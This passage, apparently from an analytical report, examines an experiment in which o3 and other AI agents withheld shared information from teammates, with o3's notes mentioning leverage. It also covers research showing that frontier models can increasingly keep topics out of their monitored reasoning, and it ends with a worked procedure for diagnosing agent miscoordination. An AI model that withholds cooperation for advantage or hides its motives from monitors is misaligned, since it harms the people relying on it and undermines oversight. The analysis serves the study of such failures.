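| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |
| **o3** | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| **o3-mini** | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the maximum output when the system made the requests for it, so it was willing to share and had lost output mainly by requesting too little. GPT-4.1-mini did badly even when every request it made succeeded, which points to a lack of skill. OpenAI's o3 did very well when the system guaranteed the answers but very badly when other copies of o3 had to provide them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 could do the work but chose not to share.

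The talk of leverage in o3's notes, described earlier, supports this reading. The notes contained 27 trading terms per 1,000 words, compared with 0.9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although there was nothing to bargain for. The bonus that nearly tripled o3's output was $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of what a task earned. The written protocol, which also helped, set out the best policy above in three short rules.

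### Withholding or overload

The case against o3-mini is much weaker, although Yadav and colleagues put it in the same group. They also report how many requests the agents answered and how many tasks the agents submitted once they held all four pieces.

| Model and condition | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3-mini, nothing automated** | 94.6% | 95.4% | 50.4% |
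| **o3-mini, requests automated** | 76.5% | 60.7% | 17.2% |
| **o3, nothing automated** | 60.1% | 44.6% | 16.9% |
| **o3, written rules** | 56.5% | 73.3% | 30.8% |
| **o3, bonus for sharing** | 68.6% | 77.4% | 49.0% |

When nothing was automated, o3-mini answered nearly every request, though an appendix gives 70.5 per cent for the same set-up, so the figure may depend on the counting method. When the system made the requests, o3-mini still answered about three quarters of them, but its output fell by two thirds.

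Small shortfalls compound when a task needs four pieces. If each piece arrives with probability 0.765, all four arrive about 34 per cent of the time (0.765⁴). If agents then submit 60.7 per cent of the tasks that are ready, they complete about 21 per cent, close to the 17.2 per cent observed. This estimate is rough, because agents already held some pieces and others could arrive later, but it shows that o3-mini could score 17.2 per cent without refusing five requests out of six.

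Selfishness also can't explain why o3-mini left four in ten ready tasks unsubmitted, because submitting a task earned money for both the agent and the group. An agent might have hesitated if it suspected that a teammate had sent a false value, since a false value would have halved the revenue. Overload seems more likely, because the automated system asked for every missing piece in every round, which may have given o3-mini more requests than it could handle while tracking its own tasks. When the researchers doubled the team to 20 agents, even Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted only 73.2 per cent of its ready tasks, down from 99.8 per cent. They attribute such drops to agents struggling to keep up.

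Delay could also account for some of the loss. If every answer came one round late, a task would take three rounds instead of two, and output would fall by about a third even if the agents eventually answered everything. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that late answers, as well as withheld ones, could cause the shortfall.

Automating o3's answers removed its chance to refuse, but also the work of answering. Its score of 94.9 per cent therefore shows that it could request and submit when it had nothing else to do. The written rules raised its output because it submitted a larger proportion of its ready tasks, while the proportion of requests it answered fell slightly. This is better explained by o3 misunderstanding or losing track of its job than by unwillingness to help. Even the bonus for sharing, which did not reward submitting, raised submissions more than answers.

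Some of o3's withholding was probably deliberate, given what it wrote and how it responded to the bonus, but the experiment doesn't show how much. A cleaner test would have the system make the requests and submit every ready task, so that the agent only had to share. It would also limit each agent to a few incoming requests per round and record how long each answer took. If o3 still answered only 60 per cent of requests, overload would be a poor explanation.

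### What agents write about their motives

The notes are imperfect evidence of motive. The required answer format put the list of actions before the note, although Yadav and colleagues describe the notes as reasoning that came before each action. This strengthens the earlier concern that a note may justify a choice instead of producing it. The agents could also reread their earlier notes, so one remark about leverage could lead to many more. The researchers found these remarks by searching for set phrases, including the single word "leverage", which would also match a harmless plan to "leverage" the team's data.

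By the same search, only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's notes contained plans to withhold information, compared with 39.3 per cent of o3's. This is evidence that the two models failed for different reasons, unless o3-mini withheld information without writing about it.

An investigator can test o3's note about keeping information as a bargaining chip instead of taking it as a confession. If the note was accurate, o3 should share more readily with an agent that offers something in return. A scripted teammate could make the same request with and without such an offer. If o3 answered both equally often, the motive stated in the note probably had little effect on its choices.

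The reasoning that many models write before answering may be better evidence, because it can shape the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several leading AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute recommended that developers monitor this reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave, but warned that the method misses some cases and may not last. In March 2026, OpenAI found that its models struggled to control what their reasoning revealed, even when they knew someone was monitoring it.

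That protection has since weakened. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK institute's tests of frontier models and concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to a news summary of the work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models are better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they find this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words. GPT-6 Astra also solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Deciding to ignore a teammate's request takes far less thought than that, so a model could do it without writing the decision down.

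The tests of control used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models hide a motive unprompted. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that such control can increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and with training on model-written text. A written plan to withhold is still worth taking seriously, but the absence of one is weak evidence of good intentions, and becomes weaker as models gain this control.

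### An ordered procedure

Suppose the purchasing agents for the bakery and the café each book a delivery slot every week. The bakery still prefers Tuesday and the café Wednesday, and the lorry is worth £30 to each firm on its preferred day and £20 on the other. Over 100 weeks, the agents book the same day only 26 times.

The investigator should first check the record and the agents' abilities, because a faulty record or a misunderstood rule would make every later result misleading. Each control below uses 100 fresh trials unless stated otherwise. With samples of that size, two rates near 50 per cent need to differ by about 14 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

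1. Read the raw answers. In four of the 74 failures, an agent gave no answer and the software recorded "Wednesday". Without those weeks, the agents matched in 26 of 96, or 27 per cent. The bakery's agent booked Tuesday 90 per cent of the time, and the café's agent booked Wednesday 79 per cent of the time.

2. Calculate how often rational players would fail. These payoffs have the same proportions as those in Bach or Stravinsky, where players who randomise in equilibrium match 48 per cent of the time. The agents do much worse than that, so the investigator needs another explanation.

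3. Check comprehension. Both agents state all eight payoffs correctly in 20 trials out of 20. They understand what each outcome is worth, though they may not use that knowledge when they choose.

4. Automate the booking. Each agent names a day and the system books it. They match in 28 trials, almost exactly as before, so misread calendars and wrong clicks are not the main problem.

5. Run the common-interest twin. Both firms now get £25 whichever day they share. The agents match in 55 trials, about as often as two coin tosses would. They evidently have no shared way of choosing a day, and the clash of interests makes the failures more frequent. When one agent can send a message in the twin, they match in 98 trials, so they can coordinate when they know each other's plans.

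6. Return to the original payoffs, replace each agent's partner with a script, and reveal what the script has booked. When the café's agent learns that its partner has booked Tuesday, it books Tuesday in 95 trials. It had failed because it didn't know what the bakery's agent would do. When the bakery's agent learns that its partner has booked Wednesday, it still books Tuesday in 88 trials and gives up a certain £20 each time. That is a deliberate refusal.

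7. Remove the reasons for refusing, one at a time. The investigator tells the bakery's agent that this is the last week and that no future partner will see what it does. It now books Wednesday in 91 trials, so it had probably been holding out to get its way in later weeks. Had it kept refusing, the investigator could have swapped its role to look for a principle, then raised the price of refusal to see how much it would pay to hurt its partner.

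The breakdown therefore involved both miscoordination by the café's agent and deliberate, though not hostile, conflict by the bakery's agent. If the café's agent could see what the bakery has booked, the lorry would come nearly every week, but almost always on a Tuesday, which would reward the bakery's agent for holding out.
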